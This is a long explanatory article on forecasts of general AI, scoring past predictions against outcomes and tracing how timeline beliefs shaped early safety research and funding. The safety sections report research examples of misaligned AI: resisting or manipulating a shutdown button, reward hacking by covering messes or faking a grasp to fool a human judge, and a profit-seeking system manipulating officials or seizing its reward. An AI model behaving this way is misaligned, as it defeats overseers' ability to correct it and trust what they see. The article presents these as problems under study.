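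The strong Metaculus question shared some of these tests and also required robotics. On the tournament's question, superforecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and experts gave it the same chance by 2046. The superforecasters' date was later than either Metaculus date, even though their question was easier to satisfy than the strong one, so the difference in criteria cannot explain the gap. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and may be unusually interested in AI, while superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting political and economic events over short periods. Neither group had a record of forecasting technology decades ahead.

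Answers also changed with the wording, as they did in the surveys. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters directly about AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or change the economy as much. The superforecasters gave it only a 13 percent chance by 2070, so they evidently thought passing the four tests would be much easier than replacing workers. Sarma and colleagues describe a later shift in the Metaculus dates, from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even on questions that include robotics.

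### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected Cotra's whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that nobody can work out how much one will need from how much the other uses. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when general AI will arrive by working out when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

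Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. A steady halving of the operations required accounts for gradual improvements to a known method but not for the discovery of a different one. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended using the model only to set a latest date for general AI. He argued that training an enormous network by trial and error is a crude way to build general AI, so if developers will be able to afford it by a certain date, cleverer methods can only bring that date forward. On this reading, Yudkowsky's point about new ideas is no objection, because new ideas would make general AI arrive sooner.

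The reply works only if the crude way would succeed, which Yudkowsky had no reason to grant. It also makes the forecast much less informative, since a latest plausible date of 2050 is compatible with general AI in 2030. Cotra, however, had used the model's output as a rough estimate of when transformative AI would arrive, and Karnofsky wrote that his own best guesses were similar. Yudkowsky's argument is a strong criticism of that use, because the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10<sup>13</sup> and the middle of the range therefore depends heavily on weights that Cotra chose by judgement.

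In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that progress since 2020 had come mostly from the growth in computing power and efficiency that Cotra set out to measure, with no change of method as drastic as Yudkowsky had seemed to predict. It also agreed with Yudkowsky that 2050 was too late. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replied that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands, because estimating the computation required was the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is too early to say that about the anchors themselves, since nobody can know how much computation general AI requires until someone builds it.

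### What later data corrected

Forecasters can check the trends, however, and one of Cotra's was badly off. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 review in which John Crox compared forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Algorithms had been getting about 3 times more efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. She had said in her report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, and hard ones.

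Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were much closer. But developers also ran their largest training jobs for longer, which she had not modelled. Together, these trends increased the computation in those jobs 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms raised the growth in effective computing power to 10.7-fold a year. The article says Cotra had expected this combined figure to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the rates in the worked example multiply to only about 2.6 before the limits apply.

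Using the measured efficiency rate in the worked example moves the date from 2044 to 2032 if there is no limit on improvement. With the thousandfold limit, the date stays at 2044, because algorithms only reach the limit sooner, in about 2026. Cotra's assumed limit therefore mattered as much as her assumed rate of progress.

Crox got a similar result from a different model. In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's calculation to include AI speeding up AI research, which gave a date of 2043. Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch's measurements and got 2030. Cotra has since moved her 50% year to 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone than the one in her 2020 report.

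None of this tests the anchors. AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds, and even hours, without being generally intelligent. Astral Codex Ten argues that this rules out the shortest horizon, but Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training, not how long a task it can finish afterwards. The short-horizon anchor requires about 10<sup>32</sup> operations with 2020 methods, and Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* put the largest run of 2025 at about 10<sup>26</sup>. Even with a thousandfold gain in efficiency, that run would be about a thousand times too small. If anything, models trained largely on predicting the next word can complete tasks lasting hours, which suggests that long horizons are less necessary than Cotra assumed.

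The recent growth in training computation may not last. *Slowdown After 2028* attributes most of it to rising budgets and estimates that hardware improves only 1.4-fold a year. If developers build the $140 billion training systems it expects for 2028, they could train models with about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, about twenty times what Cotra's assumptions allow for that year. Once budgets stop growing, another increase as large as the one from 2022 to 2028 would take about 22 years.

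## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can fully score a forecast of general AI until general AI arrives or the predicted date is long past. But the same researchers and forecasters also predicted smaller steps, such as when a robot would fold laundry, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in robotics.

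### Eleven predictions from 2016

In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about HLMI and 32 tasks. At least 24 people gave dates for each task, and they expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 within ten years. The table shows ten of the tasks, plus truck driving, which came from a separate set of questions about occupations.

| Task | 50% year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2022 | Late |
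| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | Close in 2019 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | Early, around 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Early, in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Early, in 2022 or 2023 |
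| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Partly, from 2025 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as much practice as they have had | 2034 | Not yet due |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Early, in 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Disputed in 2026 |

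Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, compared the dates forecast in 2016 with events up to 2023. It found that language tasks, including programming, had come sooner than researchers expected, while games and robotics had come later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write the history essay about three years earlier than forecast. Translation was closer to the forecast. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior professional translators, although it did worse in languages with less training text.

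The researchers surveyed made their largest error in mathematics. They expected AI to need 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students in the United States and Canada, but it took nine. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human scored 90.

The research milestone is harder to judge, because the AI has to work routinely, without help, and choose its own theorems. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she concluded she had been wrong after news that AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, though the case was more ambiguous than she first assumed. Even a clear success would have shown only that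 AI could produce one such paper.

Researchers were too optimistic in expecting a robot to match a store employee at folding laundry by 2022. In October 2023, a new group of respondents still put this in the future. One likely reason is that robots had no source of free examples comparable to what the web provided for language models. The company Aurora began carrying freight without a driver on a Texas route in 2025, but that is only part of what truck drivers do. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck driving than those in 2016 had.

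Some of the game milestones may be late because nobody pursued them. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of StarCraft II players in 2019 but did not show it could beat the very best, and DeepMind moved on to other projects. The Go milestone requires efficient learning. According to the survey, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo Zero later surpassed that version of AlphaGo after about 5 million games, still a hundred times as many as Lee. The later surveys counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task may be feasible long before anyone does it.

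The bestseller forecast is also hard to score because sales depend on more than the writing. Its date is uncertain too, since only 27 people gave one and the result depends on how their answers are combined. Averaging the probabilities, as Grace's team does, gives 2049, while the median method that Zhang and colleagues used gives 2059.

### How good the 2016 forecasts were overall

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 task forecasts after almost seven years. By his count, researchers had expected AI to reach 9 milestones by then, and it had reached 10. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probabilities:

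$$B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

- $n$ is the number of tasks.
- $p_i$ is the probability the forecasters gave to AI managing task $i$ by the scoring date.
- $o_i$ is 1 if AI had managed it and 0 if not.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concludes that the researchers did fairly well.

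The forecasters predicted the overall pace well, but their score shows little skill at predicting which tasks would come first. If Levermore scored all 32 tasks, someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which ones would have given each task a probability of 9 in 32, or 28 percent, and scored 0.22. Language tasks that came earlier than forecast and physical tasks that came later largely cancelled out in the total. Levermore could count only public achievements, so his total may be too low.

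### Python and the Millennium Prize problems

Researchers did not correct these errors in the next two rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the surveys, apparently the ones plotted in the 2016 paper's main chart. For 15 of them, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016. AI Impacts kept almost all the questions identical in 2022, so new wording does not explain the change.

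Part of this shift was unavoidable because respondents say how many years away a task is, so they cannot give a date in the past. The dates forecast in 2016 for four of the 18 tasks had passed before the 2022 survey closed: the game Angry Birds, poker, laundry and StarCraft. These forecasts could only move later, whether or not AI had managed the tasks. For the other tasks, many respondents may not have known the state of the art outside their own speciality. Respondents in 2023 still expected AI to beat testers at all Atari games only in the future, three years after DeepMind introduced Agent57.

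The 2022 respondents expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, about three years later than the 2016 group had expected. But in 2021 OpenAI had released Codex, a model that wrote short Python functions from descriptions, and GitHub began selling a coding assistant based on it in June 2022, the month the survey opened. On the plainest reading of the question, researchers predicted that something programmers could already buy was about five years away. Some may have read the question more strictly. The system it describes gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, which could mean that it has to work out the algorithm itself, without having seen thousands of sorting programs in training.

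In 2023 Grace's team added a question about when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast put this slightly later than HLMI, which had a 50% year of 2047. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The proof may not meet the condition about human input, but it came more than twenty years before the forecast date.

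### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Two of the benchmarks tested computer vision. The other two, which tested language models, were MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Computer science students scored between 40 and 90 percent on MATH, and the best model in 2021 scored 6.9 percent.

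| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90 percent probability. Progress was slower than expected only on the fourth benchmark, which tests how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to mislead it.

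Google happened to publish Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent on MATH, on 30 June, the day that settled the forecasts. A day earlier, the record was still about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. The timing increased the forecast's error, but it does little to excuse the forecasters, who had thought a result above 20 percent extremely unlikely.

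The prizes were small, about $20 per person per question, so participants may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The 50.3 percent result was near the top quarter of what the group expected for 2026. Steinhardt had found the contest's forecasts surprisingly high.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, and he had given a 41 percent chance of a lower score. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and he had given a 66 percent chance of a lower score. Both results were close to the middle of his range. Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate, but Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low.

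Steinhardt had earlier judged experts to be worse at predicting than forecasters, based partly on hallway conversations. He suggests that experts do better when they have to write down probabilities, though the experts who volunteer to do so may also be the better forecasters. The comparison also depends on the benchmark's rules. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent on MATH when it could run code, but this did not count because the contest had ruled out calculators.

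### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave 169 superforecasters and experts several months to discuss their predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of those 38 concerned AI performance. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

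| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80 percent. In their first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that it would exceed 55 percent, apparently because they had not heard about Minerva. The actual score passed 55 percent in 2023.

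Both groups' forecasts of spending were even less accurate. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025, and actual spending has followed her forecast much more closely.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so these errors did not come from a general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

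Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend. The simple rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast for the MATH benchmark.

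### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of fast progress to extrapolate from, and they did better. The website AI Digest collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Many worked in AI but were early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results in early 2026:

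| Measure | Level when people forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
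| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The levels for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some participants had not seen when they answered. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems.

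The forecasters predicted benchmarks much more accurately than revenue. They underestimated revenue partly because their starting figure was out of date, as the three companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. They overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who think about AI a lot overestimate how much others think about it.

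A broader panel did worse on a similar question. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, or five of the 15 problems, within weeks of the survey closing. A single lucky solution would have moved the score by almost seven points, but the 2030 forecast still looks clearly too low.

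### The claim that general AI is always 15 to 25 years away

People often dismiss all such forecasts on the grounds that general AI has always been predicted to be about twenty years off. The usual evidence is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year and calculated how many years ahead it was when made. More than a third were between 15 and 25 years ahead, the most common range. They also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and that predictions whose dates had already passed resembled the rest.

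The finding about experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at their prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. The error did not affect the distances.

Those distances only weakly support the popular version of the claim. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions lay outside the 15-to-25-year range. The sample also includes only people who chose to publish a date, and someone who expects general AI in 200 years has little reason to do so. AI Impacts had collected around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, according to Zhang and colleagues, so these 95 predictions are a small and possibly unusual selection. Surveys, which also reach people who would never volunteer a date, do not show the pattern.

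Even if every forecaster since 1950 had said general AI was twenty years away, they would not necessarily have been unreasonable. Suppose general AI depends on a discovery that has the same chance of coming each year until it is made, with even odds of coming within twenty years. The right forecast would then stay at twenty years until the discovery was made. The chance of waiting 62 years without success, from 1950 to 2012, would be $2^{-62/20}$, or about 12 percent, which counts against the forecast but falls well short of refuting it. A record of constant twenty-year forecasts is also a poor reason to expect a long wait now, because forecasters who ignored the evidence could be wrong in either direction.

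### Why task forecasts do not settle the date of general AI

Even if researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, their forecasts for HLMI may not be. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. If machines can do nine out of ten tasks ten years earlier than forecast and the tenth on time, HLMI arrives on time. Laundry and truck driving may therefore matter more to the date of HLMI than the Putnam does. This applies less to definitions of general AI that leave out physical work.

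Researchers in 2023 expected AI to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time as it reached HLMI, presumably because they thought it would take something close to full human ability. The proof alone does not show whether HLMI will arrive much sooner than 2047 or whether research mathematics, where a computer can check each step, needs less general ability than they supposed.

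People who expect similar benchmark scores can also disagree about when HLMI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" put the world roughly on track for that year. But participants with later HLMI dates forecast the year's results about as well as those with earlier dates. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect high scores and still expect a long wait, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench problems, for example, give quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

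In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, because it had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks. Some participants also had no consistent view of general AI. Hadshar reports that about 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a difference too large for the two extra years to explain.

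A few forecasts of general AI itself are reaching their target dates, but the early ones are not very informative. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, which was the outcome they had considered 90 percent likely. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 9 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance. Both groups will have been badly wrong if he does, but the result will barely distinguish between them if he does not.

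## How expected timelines shaped AI safety research

Safety researchers who started early had to guess what kind of machine they were preparing for, and that guess was closely linked to when they expected general AI to arrive. If it came within fifteen years, its developers would probably use existing methods, which researchers could study. If it took fifty, it might work on principles nobody had yet discovered.

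### The open letter of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced on 11 January. The letter called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It gave no forecast and did not mention general AI. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni. Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were far more worried about general AI than LeCun and Etzioni were, also signed.

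The research itself was set out in a longer document with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its short-term list began with AI's effects on the economy, then covered law and ethics, and ended with four technical problems:

- *Verification*: proving that a system meets its specification.
- *Validity*: making sure that the specification is what people wanted.
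- *Security*: protecting the system from attackers.
- *Control*: letting people correct the system once it is running.

The long-term list applied the same four problems to machines that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks. A short-term control problem might be how a self-driving car should return control to its driver, while a long-term one might be how to switch off a machine that can predict being switched off and would fail at its task as a result. Russell and colleagues thought the long-term work was worthwhile if general AI had a non-negligible chance of arriving in the foreseeable future, and they doubted that many researchers would confidently deny that chance. People with very different timelines could therefore support both lists.

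Elon Musk pledged $10 million for the kind of research the letter called for on 15 January, within days of its release, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2017) reported adding $1,186,000.

### Theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, turned to technical research in 2013. It introduced its research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that theory had to come before application where mistakes could kill people.

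Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. No computer can do this, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence. They thought Legg and Hutter's measure was the right kind of account but had a serious flaw, because a machine could score well by seizing control of the signals it received, without achieving anything in the world.

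One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples was the shutdown problem. Suppose a robot expects 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone presses its off-button first. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If its designers give it 12 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed adjusting the points so that the robot expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. But a robot that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it if it breaks, or to put one on any machine it builds. Soares and Fallenstein considered Armstrong's proposal only a partial solution.

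Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their theory would help whether superhuman machines came "in ten years or in one hundred years". That is true of a finished theory, but an unfinished one might be of little use if the machines came in ten years. They also thought it nearly impossible to begin the practical work of aligning such machines before anyone had a working design. A later version of their agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2017), described such systems as possibly decades away. Their choice of problems depended less on that estimate than on their belief that nobody yet knew how general AI would work.

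In 2016 MIRI added a second research agenda, in which Taylor et al. (2016) described eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explained that MIRI did so because future general AI might plausibly have much in common with the machine learning of the time.

### Failures that present systems could show

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) listed five ways a machine-learning system could cause an accident, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might damage things its instructions did not mention, or cheat by covering messes so that it could no longer see them. It might misjudge cases that people had no time to check, try something dangerous while learning, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they were unsafe.

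The first problem, side effects, is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a robot earns 1 point for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.01 points for every second it takes. If walking around a vase takes three seconds longer than knocking it over, breaking the vase is worth 0.03 points. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might then damage a wall or short-circuit a socket. A more general remedy is to penalise change:

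$$R' = R - \lambda \, d(s, s_0)$$

- $R$ is the reward for the task, and $R'$ is the reward after the penalty.
- $s$ is the present state of the room, and $s_0$ is its state before the robot started.
- $d$ measures how different the two states are.
- $\lambda$ sets how heavily a difference counts.

This fails when somebody else moves a chair, because the robot loses points and so has a reason to stop them. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is halfway through lifting a heavy box.

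"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) avoided forecasting. It argued that talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that its five problems would matter more as systems became more capable and autonomous. It assumed that later systems would have faults similar to those of reinforcement learning systems in 2016.

### General AI without new ideas

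Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", argued in November 2016 that researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AGI, meaning general AI that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He gave prosaic AGI a chance of more than 10 percent. If it was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

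Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work would be about ten times as valuable if advanced AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. Developers would also be more likely to have used known methods if AI came that soon. A small chance of early general AI could therefore justify a large share of the research.

His example was a company run entirely by a reinforcement-learning system that maximises profit. The shareholders benefit as long as they control its reward and the law can restrain the system. A much more capable system might manipulate officials or take control of the reward, and nobody knew how to train such a system to pursue what the shareholders actually wanted.

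Skeptics could object that researchers did not know the details of the future system. Christiano replied that they could work on the most likely design. If that design had a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the correct design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano considered the evidence for this weak, and pointed out that proving it infeasible would also be valuable, because developers would then know that they had to coordinate to avoid building prosaic AGI.

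### Goals learned from human feedback

In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on a goal that nobody could write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns by trial and error to earn the reward that the model predicts. The chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

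$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards that the model gives to each clip. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance is 73 percent. If the person chooses B, training lowers $R_A$ and raises $R_B$.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The method rewards behavior that convinces the human judge, even when the judge is wrong.

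A DeepMind team led by Jan Leike turned the method into a broader agenda in 2018. The team assumed that machines could learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. When work was too hard for people to judge unaided, AI assistants trained in the same way would help them. This agenda didn't depend on when general AI would arrive either, but it required that advanced systems could learn from rewards.

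The four agendas look very different as bets on when and how general AI would arrive:

| Agenda | If general AI comes soon, from known methods | If it comes late, from new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Theory first | Theory probably unfinished | Most valuable |
| Concrete problems | Directly useful | Useful if the same faults recur |
| Prosaic AGI | Most valuable | Useful if new systems keep some old techniques |
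| Human feedback | Ready to use, but only as good as the judges | Useful if new systems still learn from rewards |

### Karnofsky's estimate and what it paid for

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, had to decide how much the foundation should spend on AI risk. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI (AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) within 20 years. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support 10 percent, but highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent.

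Karnofsky gave surveys little weight because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three friends early in their machine learning careers: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With other researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet reproduce. It was not clear that the list was long, or that any item on it required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates pointed to 10 percent or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that his friends were not a representative sample and that readers could not check the conversations, which he had not recorded.

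Karnofsky wrote that without the estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but a lower priority. The estimate also weakened an objection he had once accepted, that early technical work would probably be irrelevant to later systems. In a second 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had also dropped this objection because he had learned of problems that seemed worth solving however long transformative AI took.

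These are some of the grants that followed:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over three years |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | $1,995,425 |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years |
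| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (renewal) | $11,955,246 over five years |

OpenAI received more than half of this $56.4 million. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the size of the grant partly by timelines, arguing that if transformative AI came within 20 years, AI safety would matter more and OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. The grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy described the purpose of its funding for Russell's centre as establishing AI safety as an academic field. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives a similar aim for the renewal, to expand research and the training of students.

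Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's theoretical agenda partly by how useful it would be if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Its advisers and outside academics reviewed five of MIRI's results, and the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced such AI in that time. They also thought progress had been slow, about what a bright graduate student might do without supervision in one to three years. Open Philanthropy therefore turned down a grant of $1.5 million a year. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early.

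These decisions depended on a few closely connected people. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had informed Karnofsky's estimate, and they and Christiano advised on the MIRI grant and co-wrote "Concrete Problems". By March 2017 Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. Karnofsky's estimate, the preferred research and the largest grant were therefore not independent signs that the field was moving in one direction, though this does not make the estimate wrong.

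Karnofsky kept to his estimate. In 2021 he wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he saw a more than 10 percent chance by 2036 and about a 50 percent chance by 2060.

### Present harms and future systems

Many researchers thought this attention was going to the wrong problems. In *Nature* in October 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about future AI were distracting people from the risks of systems already in use. Hospitals and courts were adopting these systems without an agreed method for assessing their effects on the people subject to them.

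The two sides sometimes wanted the same research. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects responses to a US government consultation in 2016. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, but that research on safer and more robust AI was urgently needed. Nick Bostrom's institute asked for work on reward hacking and on overseeing systems with little human feedback. X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed work on the same two problems, and on the other three from "Concrete Problems", as a way to make better products.

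Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. They said research on making systems reliable and understandable could serve both, and the rules and institutions governments set up for present AI would influence how they handled later AI. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels mixed up four separate questions: how advanced the technology is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. For example, a program that recommends videos is existing technology, but if it slowly changes a country's politics, the effects may be lasting, severe and hard to predict, so neither label fully describes the problem.

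Better labels do not remove the competition for money and time, however. A researcher working on the shutdown problem has less time to audit software used by courts. Some problems also apply mainly to current systems or mainly to future ones. Resistance to being switched off, for example, is not a risk with present-day software for sorting job applications, although that software may discriminate.

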